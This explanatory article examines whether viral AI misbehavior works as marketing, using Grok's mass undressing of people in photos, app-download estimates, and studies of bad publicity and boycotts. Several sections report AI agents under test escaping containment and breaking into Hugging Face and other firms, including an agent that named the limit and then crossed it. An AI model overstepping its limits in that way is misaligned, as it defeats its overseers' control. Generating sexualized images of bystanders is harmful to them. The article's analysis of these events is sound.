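# Does viral AI misbehavior work as marketing for the company that shipped it?

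## What is viral AI misbehavior, and how could one tell that it helped the company?

Viral AI misbehavior is conduct by an AI system, either released or in testing, that breaks its maker's stated rules or ordinary decency and gets wide attention in the news or on social media. Well-known cases range from 2016, when a Microsoft chatbot denied the Holocaust on Twitter, to 2026, when models being tested broke into other companies' servers. Such episodes bring a company more publicity than most advertising budgets could buy, and many people suspect that this publicity does the company more good than harm.

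The case of Grok shows why the suspicion is hard to check. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It has its own app and website and also answers requests publicly on X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, X added a button that let anyone with an account alter any picture on the site with Grok, and users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in real photographs. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that at least 41 percent sexualized women. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal case under a law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

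Meanwhile, Grok rose from 44th on Apple's App Store the day after Christmas to 4th in January, and from 62nd to 13th on Google Play, according to Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings*. Nobody can tell from chart positions alone whether the scandal caused the climb or whether the climb was worth anything to xAI.

### Three kinds of misbehavior

Public registers of AI failures define incidents by harm. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer archive, has a deliberately broad scope, with examples that include a driverless car killing a pedestrian and a trading algorithm setting off a market crash. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, includes the event because an AI system led directly to an attempted attack on another company's computers, although it did no damage. Neither register requires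 the public to have heard of the event. For the question of marketing, the definition has to include publicity, because a failure can't promote a company if nobody hears about it.

Cases that fit this definition differ in what the public can do with the news. When a public chatbot offends people, for example by insulting a user or praising a dictator, screenshots circulate, and curious readers can open the product and try to provoke it again. When a tool harms people at its users' request, as Grok did with the photographs, the victims are bystanders. Some people want that service, and they can learn from news reports where to get it.

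Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can also break rules during a task or a test. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that in July 2026, models under test at OpenAI escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ordinary customers cannot buy that behavior or try it for fun, so if it helps OpenAI at all, it must do so by making the models look powerful to business buyers and investors.

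The main cases, in order of date:

- March 2016: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust.
- February 2023: Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users and declared its love to a journalist.
- August 2024: Grok's new image generator produced shocking pictures of politicians, among them Kamala Harris in a bikini, as The Columbian reported.
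- May 2025: Grok obeyed requests on X to remove women's clothes in photographs, until a press report led to refusals, according to Digital Camera World.
- July 2025: Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler".
- December 2025 to January 2026: Grok undressed people in photographs on a mass scale.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
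- 5 August 2026: Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).
- 9 September 2026: Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which its first search had missed, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.
- September 2026: Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, a case that Willison (2026) noted on his weblog.

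### From attention to money

For a scandal to help the company, several things must happen in turn. People must notice the product, and some of them must download it. Data firms estimate these installs by the day or month. Some of those who download it must then become active users, meaning they use it at least once in a given day or month. Retention is the share of new users still using the product after a stated time, and paid conversion is the share of users who become paying customers. Investors can buy in at any point, because they act on what they expect from the later steps.

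Attention can change demand for a product in two ways. The awareness effect is the rise in demand from more people knowing the product exists, whatever they think of it. The evaluation effect is the change in demand from people thinking better or worse of a product they already know. A scandal normally raises demand through awareness and lowers it through evaluation, so a company can gain installs while its reputation gets worse.

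The chain can break at any step. Interest often passes before it becomes a habit. During the furor of August 2024, posts about Grok peaked two days after xAI announced the image generator, according to a count cited by The Columbian. Many people may also install an app without continuing to use it. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, collected 100 million sign-ups in five days in 2023 without a scandal, but within weeks outside data pointed to a marked drop in daily use, according to a CNBC report cited in Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023).

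People may even keep using an app without paying for it. According to Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*, the share of American Grok users who stopped using the app fell from 45 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 36 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Yet in a large American survey reported in IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*, 0.174 percent of respondents paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, against 0.173 percent a year earlier. The winter therefore looks like a success when judged by retention but not when judged by payment. App data also miss most of what businesses do with AI, because companies usually connect to a model directly through its programming interface, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. A scandal could therefore attract consumers and put off corporate buyers, but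 download charts would show only the first effect.

Timing also makes it hard to credit the scandal with attracting investment. In the first full week of January, xAI announced a $20 billion funding round, well over its $15 billion target (Bowden, 2026, *xAI Raises $20B Series E to Accelerate Product Innovation and Expand*). The surge of undressing requests had begun about a week earlier, and investors almost certainly agreed most of the terms before then. The round is therefore evidence that the scandal did not scare them off at the last moment, but it provides very little evidence that the scandal attracted them.

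### The missing comparison

A scandal brought a company users if the company has more users than it would have had without the scandal. Nobody can observe how many users it would have had if X had added the same button but Grok had refused to undress anyone, so that number has to be estimated. The crudest estimate extends the trend from before the scandal.

According to figures from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, reported by AIgazine, Grok had about 10 million downloads in November 2025, just over 11 million in December (a rise of 11.7 percent), and about 16 million in January. If downloads had kept growing at December's rate, January's total would have been about 12.3 million (11 million × 1.117), roughly 3.7 million below the reported figure. The scandal can't be credited with all of those extra downloads, because they also include the effects of anything else unusual about that January.

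The biggest confound is the new feature itself. It is hard to separate a scandal's effect from that of a product launch at about the same time. This launch confound affects most of the famous cases, since AI systems tend to misbehave when they are new and strangers are testing them. Posts in PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) show that X users were already complaining about the image editor on 24 December, and the wider outcry followed within days, according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). Image tools also attract users without any outrage. Google's Gemini raised its share of the chatbot app market from 14.7 to 25.2 percent in the year to January 2026, according to the Apptopia figures that Nolan cites, helped by a popular image generator and with no comparable scandal. The two causes are harder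 to separate than usual for Grok, because people objected to one use of the feature that X had just launched.

App rankings also change with the season. People get new devices at Christmas and fill them with apps, and new apps crowd into the charts, as the venture capital firm GV describes in *Unboxing 2026*. A ranking from 26 December is therefore a poor baseline. Other apps also did well in January. In *Another Billion Dollar Month*, Ariel estimated that downloads of the ten most popular apps rose 6 percent after a dip in December, and that ChatGPT had its biggest month ever.

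A company's response to the misbehavior can also raise its downloads and subscriptions. By 9 January xAI had restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers while leaving it free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A user who lost access on X could install the app to keep generating images, and would count as a new download. Another might subscribe to X to regain a feature that had been free the week before. Neither response would mean that the bad press had improved the user's opinion of xAI.

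X's traffic shows how easily the effect of an unrelated event could be mistaken for that of a scandal. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history after a four-day surge. Conger and colleagues observed that he did not mention the images. American forces had just captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and DDIA, a group that studies online discussion, found 806 million interactions with posts about the capture across social media between 3 and 6 January. A more convincing test would take countries that all got the new button and compare those where the scandal made headlines with those where people heard little of it.

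Even install counts are estimates. Apple and Google do not publish monthly downloads, so outside firms model them from visible signals such as store rankings, using methods and data that differ considerably (Ineza, 2026, *What tools provide reliable estimates for app downloads and revenue?*). Apptopia works backward from an app's rank and claims to come within 20 percent of the true number, though it considers its trends more reliable than its totals. Appfigures trains its models on apps whose owners share their real numbers and gives its typical error as 5 to 25 percent.

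These margins are large next to the effect in question. Similarweb estimated 16 million for January, while AppMagic estimated more than 20 million, a figure Social Media Today took from the Wall Street Journal. Two firms with errors of 20 percent could easily produce both numbers from the same true total, and the gap between them is larger than the 3.7 million above trend. Appfigures' estimate of 7 million covers only Apple's store, so it doesn't contradict the other two. The safest practice is to follow one firm's series over time and never to subtract one firm's December from another's January. Chart positions are even weaker evidence, because an app's rank also depends on how its rivals did that day.

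Collections of past incidents do not supply the comparison either. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 reported failures of chatbots and similar systems, and named damage to reputation as the main harm to the company in almost 90 percent of them. But their scale counts negative coverage in major international media as severe damage whatever happened to sales afterward, so it assumes that bad publicity hurts the company, which is the point in dispute. They also acknowledge that they saw only failures that somebody had publicized. Their most useful finding here may be that 69 percent of the incidents led to no change in the product and only 12 percent to a shutdown.

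### Benefit, expectation and intent

People who call a scandal good marketing may mean that the company benefited from it, expected to benefit, or arranged it. These claims need different evidence. The comparison above tests whether the company benefited, regardless of its motives. A benefit is enough to create a bad incentive, because a company that profits from an accident has less reason to prevent the next one, even if nobody there wanted the first.

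Expectation concerns what people inside the company believed beforehand, and there is some evidence of this for xAI. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin drew on former employees and internal documents to describe a push for popularity in which Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", while xAI loosened its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings. This is evidence that xAI expected sexual content to attract users, but much weaker evidence that it expected public outrage to attract them. Musk's boasts about download charts in January came after the event, so they show only that he liked the result. On the other side, SpaceX, which has since bought xAI, listed harm to its reputation from Grok among the risks in its stock-market filing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lawyers write such lists to be exhaustive, so one entry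 is weak evidence.

To show that a company arranged a scandal, one would need evidence that somebody chose to let the system misbehave, or to spread the misbehavior, for publicity. The closest evidence in Grok's case is that Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images made by Grok in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Musk plainly promoted the feature, but the image counts can't show whether he wanted what users then did with it.

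By Anthropic's account, the agents' break-ins were accidents, but the company chose to make them public. It wrote that neither it nor its testing partner knew the test machines could reach the internet, and that the two affected organizations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. A company can publish such incidents out of duty, out of fear that the story will leak, or partly to make its models look capable.

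## Why does AI misbehavior draw more attention than an AI that works?

A scandal can change demand for a company's product only if people hear about it, and people ignore most news about software. The social scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard explanation in a 1971 essay on organizations: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (traced to its source in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, quotes Simon's conclusion that people must ration their attention among too many sources. News gets very little of it. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that most users spend less than five minutes a month on the top 25 news sites combined.

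Chatbots compete for attention with products that do much the same things. When one answers a question correctly, people have little reason to post about it, because its rivals would have given roughly the same answer. An insult or a break-in is unexpected and sets one product apart from the others. This probably matters most to a company whose chatbot is neither the best known nor clearly better than the rest, since it has few other ways to get into the news.

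Success can also be news if it is rare enough. In the tongue-in-cheek column *Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta*, Bordoloi (2026) claims that people talk about good AI only a fraction as much as about dangerous AI. He gives no count, and he lists a mathematical breakthrough alongside the break-ins among the season's great dramas. Attention may depend more on how unusual an event is than on whether the AI behaved well. Misbehavior is still the easier way to be unusual, because a careless release can cause a scandal in an afternoon, while solving a famous problem takes a lab years of research.

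### What the headline trials found

The best experimental evidence on negative news comes from Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Robertson and colleagues obtained the records of 22,743 of the site's trials from January 2013 to April 2015, with about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks. They kept the 12,448 trials that compared different headlines.

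They then counted negative words, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In an average headline of about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. On average, 1.39 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 percent, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. The effect is small but well established within this dataset. According to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, two research teams separately sent the same journal nearly identical results in the same week and then merged their papers. Both teams had used the Upworthy records, so their agreement supports the analysis but doesn't show that the result holds on other sites.

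Each trial changed only a story's wording, so the trials show that negative wording attracts readers to a given story, but not whether a story about a chatbot's failure attracts more readers than one about its success. The results for particular emotions also fit poorly with the popular account of AI scandals. Fear words lowered clicks, and anger words had no clear effect. Moral words also lowered clicks, and they weakened the effect of negative words in the same headline. Blended emotions such as outrage and disapproval were associated with more clicks, but only in a more exploratory analysis.

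*A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by the American privacy group EPIC, suggests that news outlets may write fear-inducing headlines about AI to get more views. The Upworthy trials give little support to the idea that frightening headlines get more views. But the trials ended almost a year before Microsoft released Tay, and readers may respond differently to a frightening headline about a product they use every day.

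Robertson and colleagues point to earlier studies that linked fear, anger and moral language to more sharing on social media, with larger effects than those in their own study of clicks. They suggest that people click in private on whatever interests them, but share in public, partly to show others where they stand. A screenshot of a chatbot praising Hitler suits that purpose well, because one person can post it to condemn the company and another to make a joke. Most of the research on sharing is correlational, however, so people may simply use moral language about events that would have spread anyway.

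### How users turn a bad answer into publicity

Chatbot failures draw some of their attention because, unlike the failures of most other faulty products, anyone can try to reproduce them. Readers can type the same request into the same chatbot and see what happens, and each attempt adds to the product's traffic. If the chatbot misbehaves again, they can post evidence that the company hasn't fixed the problem, and if it refuses, they can post that the company has, naming the product in either case.

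A reader can also judge a screenshot of a chatbot's misbehavior in seconds, without a reporter's help, because it shows the request and the answer, often with the product's name. On X, users don't need a screenshot, because Grok posts its replies publicly under its own name. A biased loan-approval system may do more harm, but its bias shows only in statistics, so someone has to investigate before there is anything to publish.

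Users also compete to provoke worse behavior than the last example. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became widely known after agents there reportedly founded a religion called "Crustafarianism" and debated their own consciousness. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) attributes some of the controversy to people who had manipulated their agents into saying outrageous things.

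When people compete to provoke a chatbot, the public gets a distorted view of it. Suppose the chatbot gives an outrageous answer once in 10,000 attempts. If 100,000 people each try once, about ten will succeed, and everyone else will see those ten answers and none of the dull ones. The company gets material it neither pays for nor controls, which makes the product look far wilder than an ordinary user would find it.

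Finally, a chatbot seems to have a character. It has a name and speaks in the first person, and its makers train it to have a personality. A story about a faulty car has a manufacturer and victims, but a story about a faulty chatbot also appears to have a culprit that people can question. When X suspended Grok's account, users asked Grok why, which EPIC gives as an example of treating software as a person. Grok's answer could then become another story, even though a chatbot has no special knowledge of why a company took action against it.

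Much of this does not apply to the agent break-ins of 2026, since the public had no chat window to try or photograph. But the agents left written records, which supplied the quotations. One agent in the OpenAI test wrote in a note, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Lines like that need little editing to become a story. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) presented two long investigations to Axios readers as a countdown. A day later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel posted a long, vivid account of the same incident, which drew 685,000 views, according to Furze's *Rogue AI*.

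### How long the attention lasts

Little data exists on how quickly the attention fades. A view count like Patel's shows that a story reached people, but not how many finished it or remembered the company a month later. One of the few daily counts, from August 2024, shows that posts about Grok peaked within two days.

The Hugging Face story lasted much longer, judging by the dates of the coverage. Hugging Face reported an intrusion in mid-July, and disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta kept the subject in the news into early August. Basu's and Patel's pieces came at the end of August, more than five weeks after OpenAI's admission, because the investigators had just published their reports. Journalists were still arguing about how to describe the incident in October. Reporters get nothing new from a funny or shocking screenshot after the first few days, but an investigation produces new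 documents, each of which puts the company's name back in the news. These dates show only that coverage continued, not how many people were still reading it.

Attention to one story also leaves less for others. Newport argues in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the AI story of the summer should have been the uncertain finances of labs about to sell shares to the public, and that stories about rogue agents dominated technology news instead. If he is right, the break-ins helped the labs in a way that download charts would not show. However, he gives an impression of the coverage rather than a count of articles, and the financial press may well have covered the labs' finances throughout.

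### The dispute over "going rogue"

Within days of OpenAI's admission, reporters had settled on the phrase "gone rogue". NPR ran an Associated Press story on 23 July under the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collected other early coverage, including a Wall Street Journal line about "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and an AP joke that the director of *The Terminator* had warned everyone. An Irish technology columnist complained in TechCentral.ie's *Agentic AI* (2026) that the reports seemed accurate but were "almost entirely uninformative".

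In September, the AP's style guide told journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, on the grounds that they "do not think, feel, want or understand". Anika Collier Navaroli took up the advice a month later in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. She compared the agents to a child in her family who had figured out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi, which nobody would call escaping containment. She argued that reporters who borrow the companies' humanizing language help hide the people who designed the systems. Like the AP, she recommended that reporters describe what a system does and how well it performs, name its makers and identify the people it might affect. She also advised them to ask experts.

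Critics of the phrase "going rogue" object mainly that it hides the company's decisions. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio lists several in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. OpenAI switched off the models' safety mechanisms for the test. It set them 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. OpenAI also let the models fetch software through an internet-connected intermediary, and it did not monitor the run. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, makes the same complaint about "escape" and "hallucinate", and calls such words convenient for the companies.

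In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the institute, says that the framing lets OpenAI escape blame while presenting its models as extremely powerful. If she is right, journalists' wording promotes OpenAI even when they mean to warn the public. Whether it impresses buyers and investors is a separate question.

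Others think the phrase "going rogue" is fair. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts that OpenAI's model kept the goal it had been given, a high score on the test, but calls the conclusion that it did not go rogue "deeply misleading". He compares the model to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by making paperclips without limit. That AI never changes its goal either, so a definition under which it "didn't go rogue" reassures people when they ought to worry.

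In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) defends describing agents in human terms because doing so helps predict their behavior. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents divided into planners and executors, and some argued or refused to cooperate. He argues that someone who thinks of agents as roughly like people would have expected this, while someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each case. He also denies that such language excuses anyone. If overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, he argues, everybody would have blamed OpenAI even though interns have minds.

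Some of the loudest objections to the AP's advice came from inside the industry. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand" and noted that they have solved famous mathematical problems. These companies gain if the public believes that AIs think and understand, which is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it.

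The records of the OpenAI test support part of each side's case. The agent wrote that breaking into outside systems was "outside intended scope", and just after that it wrote that it should continue. Ahmed quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that Anthropic's agents were only doing what people had told them to do. That description does not fit OpenAI's agent, which stated the limit correctly and then crossed it. "Rogue" is a reasonable short word for that, but it describes only the last step in a series that began with OpenAI's choices. As a headline, it leaves out the steps the company could have taken differently.

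Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing what people built a system to do and naming people as the ones who act. They admit that the results can be longer and a little clunky, which is a serious handicap in a headline. Even opponents of the phrase "going rogue" use it to attract readers. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) has it in the title and calls it great for clickbait. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, warns that human terms can exaggerate the threat, but neither he nor the phrase's defenders present data on how readers interpret it. A trial like Upworthy's could provide that data by showing people the same story under either "AI goes rogue" or "OpenAI test breaches another company", then asking whom they blame and how capable they think the model is.

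## When does bad publicity raise sales?

Researchers have measured whether bad publicity's awareness effect or its evaluation effect is larger for books, canned beans, beer, music streaming and cars. These products differ from chatbots, so the findings apply only partly to AI.

### Bad reviews and unknown authors

*Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen, 2010) examined how bad New York Times reviews affected book sales. Earlier researchers had found that bad press only did harm, but they had mostly studied well-known products, such as big Hollywood films. Berger and colleagues expected bad reviews to help little-known products.

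The researchers collected weekly national sales for 244 hardcover fiction titles published between 2001 and 2003 that received full-length reviews in the Times. The median book sold 368 copies a week. Book reviews don't come with star ratings, so the researchers had to classify them. They used a program to pick out sentences likely to contain an opinion, shuffled them, and scored each as positive, negative or neutral without seeing the rest of the review. A review counted as negative if it had more negative sentences than positive ones.

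Comparing these books with ones that the Times ignored would have been misleading, because editors may choose books that were going to sell anyway. Berger and colleagues instead compared each book with itself, using up to four weeks of sales on either side of the review. In simplified form, their equation was:

ln(this week's sales ÷ last week's sales) = effect of the review + effects of the season and the book's age + error

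The ratio puts bestsellers and obscure books on the same scale. It also accounts for the fall in most books' weekly sales after the first few weeks, so a review that only slows the fall counts as helping. The researchers estimated separate effects for good and bad reviews, and for authors with at most one earlier book, two to nine, or ten or more.

Good reviews raised book sales by 32 to 52 percent, whether the author was new or established. Bad reviews raised sales by 45 percent for the newest authors and lowered them by about 15 percent for the most established ones. They had no clear effect for authors in between. Sales of *Fierce People*, by the little-known Dirk Wittenborn, more than quadrupled after a reviewer complained that its characters "do not have personalities".

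The 45 percent gain for new authors and the 15 percent loss for established ones are rough estimates, though people often quote them as exact. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range from a loss of 2 percent to a gain of 116 percent for new authors, and from a loss of 29 percent to a gain of 5 percent for established ones. The estimate for established authors rests on only 23 books. The paper also takes the 15 percent straight from the logarithm, and converting it the same way as the gains gives 13.5 percent. The difference between the two groups is statistically firmer than either number, so the study supports the idea that fame changes the effect of a bad review better than it supports any particular figure.

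There is also some evidence that the reviews caused the changes in sales. Among the 33 books with sales data by metropolitan area, the reviews had a larger effect in New York City, where the newspaper has many of its readers.

Besides raising awareness, a review in the Times could help a new author because the Times reviews few books, so readers may take any review as a sign that a book matters. Berger and colleagues reply that such a sign would also have helped established authors, whose sales fell. That reply is not decisive, because readers hardly need a Times review to know that an author of ten books matters. A news report that a chatbot praised Hitler carries no such endorsement, so if this explanation is even partly right, the 45 percent increase overstates what a scandal could do for an unknown product.

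### Remembering the name and forgetting the criticism

Berger and colleagues ran two experiments to find out why bad reviews might help sales. In the first, 252 people read either a good or a bad review, which the researchers attributed to either *The Appeal*, an eagerly awaited thriller by John Grisham, or *The Report*, a book they had made up. Half then immediately rated how likely they were to buy the book, and the other half did so after a long series of unrelated tasks.

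People who had read the bad review of Grisham's book were less keen to buy it than those who had read the good one, with or without the delay. The bad review of the invented book also made people less keen to buy it at first, but after the delay, readers of both reviews were equally keen. The researchers suggest that people connect criticism of a familiar author to what they already know about him, and so remember it. With an unfamiliar title, they may later recall only that they have heard of it.

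This experiment had no group that read nothing about the book, so it can't show that a bad review is better than no review. In the second experiment, 137 people each read a review of one of the two books and later rated both, so the unreviewed book served as the comparison. After a delay, a bad review had made people less likely to buy the Grisham and more likely to buy the invented book, although the increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

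Reading a review raised people's awareness of the invented book by 48 points on a 700-point scale, compared with 9 points among people who had read about the other book. The review did not improve their opinion of the invented book, but the rise in awareness statistically accounted for part of their greater interest in buying it. These are small changes in what people said they would do, measured after a delay filled only by some unrelated tasks. The sales data cover a more realistic delay, since many readers would have seen the review at home and bought the book later in a shop.

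Alan Sorensen, one of the researchers, said in Stanford GSB's *When Is Bad Publicity Good?* (2011) that companies in crowded markets worry more about being known than about being liked, and that any publicity is valuable to them. A company launching a new chatbot is in a fairly similar position.

Bad publicity doesn't always reduce sales of famous products, however. Berger and colleagues also looked at Amazon's sales rankings for Michael Jackson's albums in 2003 and 2004, and found that the albums sold better when he was in the news over child molestation charges or for dangling his baby over a balcony. Jackson was already famous, but the news may have reminded people of his music. The researchers call this evidence far from conclusive, but it suggests that a famous product can gain from a scandal that isn't about its quality.

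### Boycotts that failed and boycotts that worked

Boycotts resemble AI scandals more than book reviews do, because customers are angry at what a company did, not just disappointed in its product. In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food brand Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), the media ran more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, and only 18 of them mentioned the buycott.

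*Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, by Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, found that Goya's sales rose after bad publicity, by 22 percent overall and by 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties. The study used the purchase records of 33,486 households that had bought Goya at least once in 2019 or 2020. Latino households, the brand's core customers, did not cut back. In the first two weeks, 16.9 percent of Goya's buyers were buying it for the first time, but the whole increase in sales disappeared within three weeks.

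Researchers disagree about whether Goya's new customers were making a political point or had just noticed the brand. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on “Frontiers”*, point out that Trump and his daughter Ivanka appeared in the media holding Goya products, which could have worked like a celebrity advertisement. Sales rose by 9.2 percent even in heavily Democratic counties, where few people can have bought Goya to support Trump.

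In their *Rejoinder* (2023), Liaukonytė and colleagues reply that people who discover a product through publicity should keep buying it longer than people who buy it to support a cause, because one purchase can be enough to show support. They concede that they cannot completely separate the two motives. Whichever motive mattered more, too few of the new buyers kept buying for the gain to last.

The *Rejoinder* also covers a boycott of Spotify, the case here most like a chatbot with paying subscribers. In January 2022, the musician Neil Young demanded that Spotify remove his songs because it would not restrict false claims about Covid-19 on Joe Rogan's podcast. Users called for a boycott, websites explained how to cancel, and Spotify's shares fell 12 percent at about the same time.

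Liaukonytė and colleagues used card payments by 1.56 million Americans to compare the eight weeks after the scandal with Spotify's earlier trend, adjusting for the season. They found no effect on the number of paying subscribers or revenue. They could not see whether people on the free service left or listened less, which would matter for a chatbot with mostly free users.

The beer brand Bud Light fared much worse after it worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, on a social media post in April 2023 and conservatives called for a boycott. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales fell by 28 percent over the next three months. In the last quarter of the year, sales were still 32 percent below normal.

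The economist Aljoscha Janssen reached a similar figure with different data. He followed 585 American households that had regularly bought Bud Light and compared the change in their purchases with the change in other households'. According to a blog post on his study, *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026), these households cut their purchases of Bud Light by 34 to 37 percent. Other beers replaced only about half of the lost volume.

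Tesla's losses may have been larger. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Elon Musk's political activities reduced Tesla's American sales by 1 million to 1.26 million cars between October 2022, when he completed his purchase of Twitter, and April 2025. Tesla sold about 1.5 million cars in the United States in that time.

One study of how Musk's politics affected Tesla sales compared monthly vehicle registrations across counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Before October 2022, Tesla registrations were growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. Then the pattern reversed. The study's first method assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line without Musk's politics.

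A wholly Democratic county's lead over a wholly Republican one in monthly Tesla sales would have grown by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 vehicles on the road each month before the break, and shrunk by about 0.05 each month after it. The shortfall from the earlier trend therefore grew by about 0.2 each month, reaching about six Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles after 30 months (30 × 0.2).

The second method compares Teslas with other electric cars and hybrids in the same counties, and assumes that every sale Tesla lost went to one of those cars. It gives the higher figure, 1.26 million. Sales of the rival cars were 17 to 22 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

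Both methods assume that Musk's politics neither attracted nor put off Republican buyers, which fits the surveys the researchers cite. The estimates could also include the effects of other changes, such as rivals releasing models that appealed especially to Democrats. Forecasting 30 months ahead with a straight line is also risky. But the two methods depend on different assumptions and give similar answers, so the whole effect is unlikely to be an error.

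Several differences help explain why Bud Light and Tesla suffered while Goya and Spotify did not:

- Only 7 percent of American households regularly bought Goya products, so few people could boycott it, while anyone could join the buycott. Bud Light and Tesla had far more customers to lose relative to the strangers they could win.
- A Bud Light drinker could pick up a similar beer from the same shelf. A Spotify subscriber who left would lose years of playlists.
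- Other people see what someone drinks in a bar or drives to work, but not which beans they buy or which app plays their music.
- Musk kept giving his critics new reasons to be angry, from mass layoffs at Twitter to his work for the Trump administration. In Bud Light's case, shops gave the beer less space as sales fell, so even people who had no interest in the boycott saw less of it.

Offending a brand's core customers does not seem to be enough to lower its sales. Goya's sales rose after its scandal, even though its customers had been more concentrated in Democratic counties than those of any of the other 300 or so leading brands that Tuchman and her coauthors examined. The four cases differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most.

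Chatbots resemble both groups. As with Spotify, people mostly use them in private and build up a history they may not want to lose. But users can switch to a free rival in seconds, much as light beer drinkers can easily change brands. The volume of online anger is a poor guide to what users will do. Posts about the Goya and Spotify boycotts died out within two weeks and didn't predict what happened to sales in either case.

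### Whom people blame when an algorithm errs

In these boycotts people were angry about human decisions. They may be more forgiving if a machine made the mistake. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) tested this in a series of experiments, including one in which 403 adults read about an investment firm. Those who read that an algorithm had lost customers' money rated the firm 4.55 on average, while those who read that a manager had lost it rated the firm 3.63. When the firm had made no mistake, the ratings did not depend on who did the work.

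In another experiment, participants were told that an electronics company had run a charity campaign with an offensive headline about destroying "the Chinese virus". They could donate up to $1.50 of their pay through the company. On average, they gave 21 cents if told that an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if told that managers had.

Srinivasan and Abi explain the leniency by how people think about minds. People believe that an algorithm is less able than a person to intend what it does, so they hold it less responsible, and they think less badly of the brand. It follows that the leniency should shrink as the algorithm becomes more like a person. The researchers tested four ways of making it so, with these average ratings of the company (higher is better):

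| What made the algorithm humanlike | The mistake | Plain algorithm | Humanlike algorithm | Human in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name, "Charles" | Investment losses | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| The ability to learn from data | Offensive posts on Twitter | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Judging personality instead of test scores | Unfair university rejections | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
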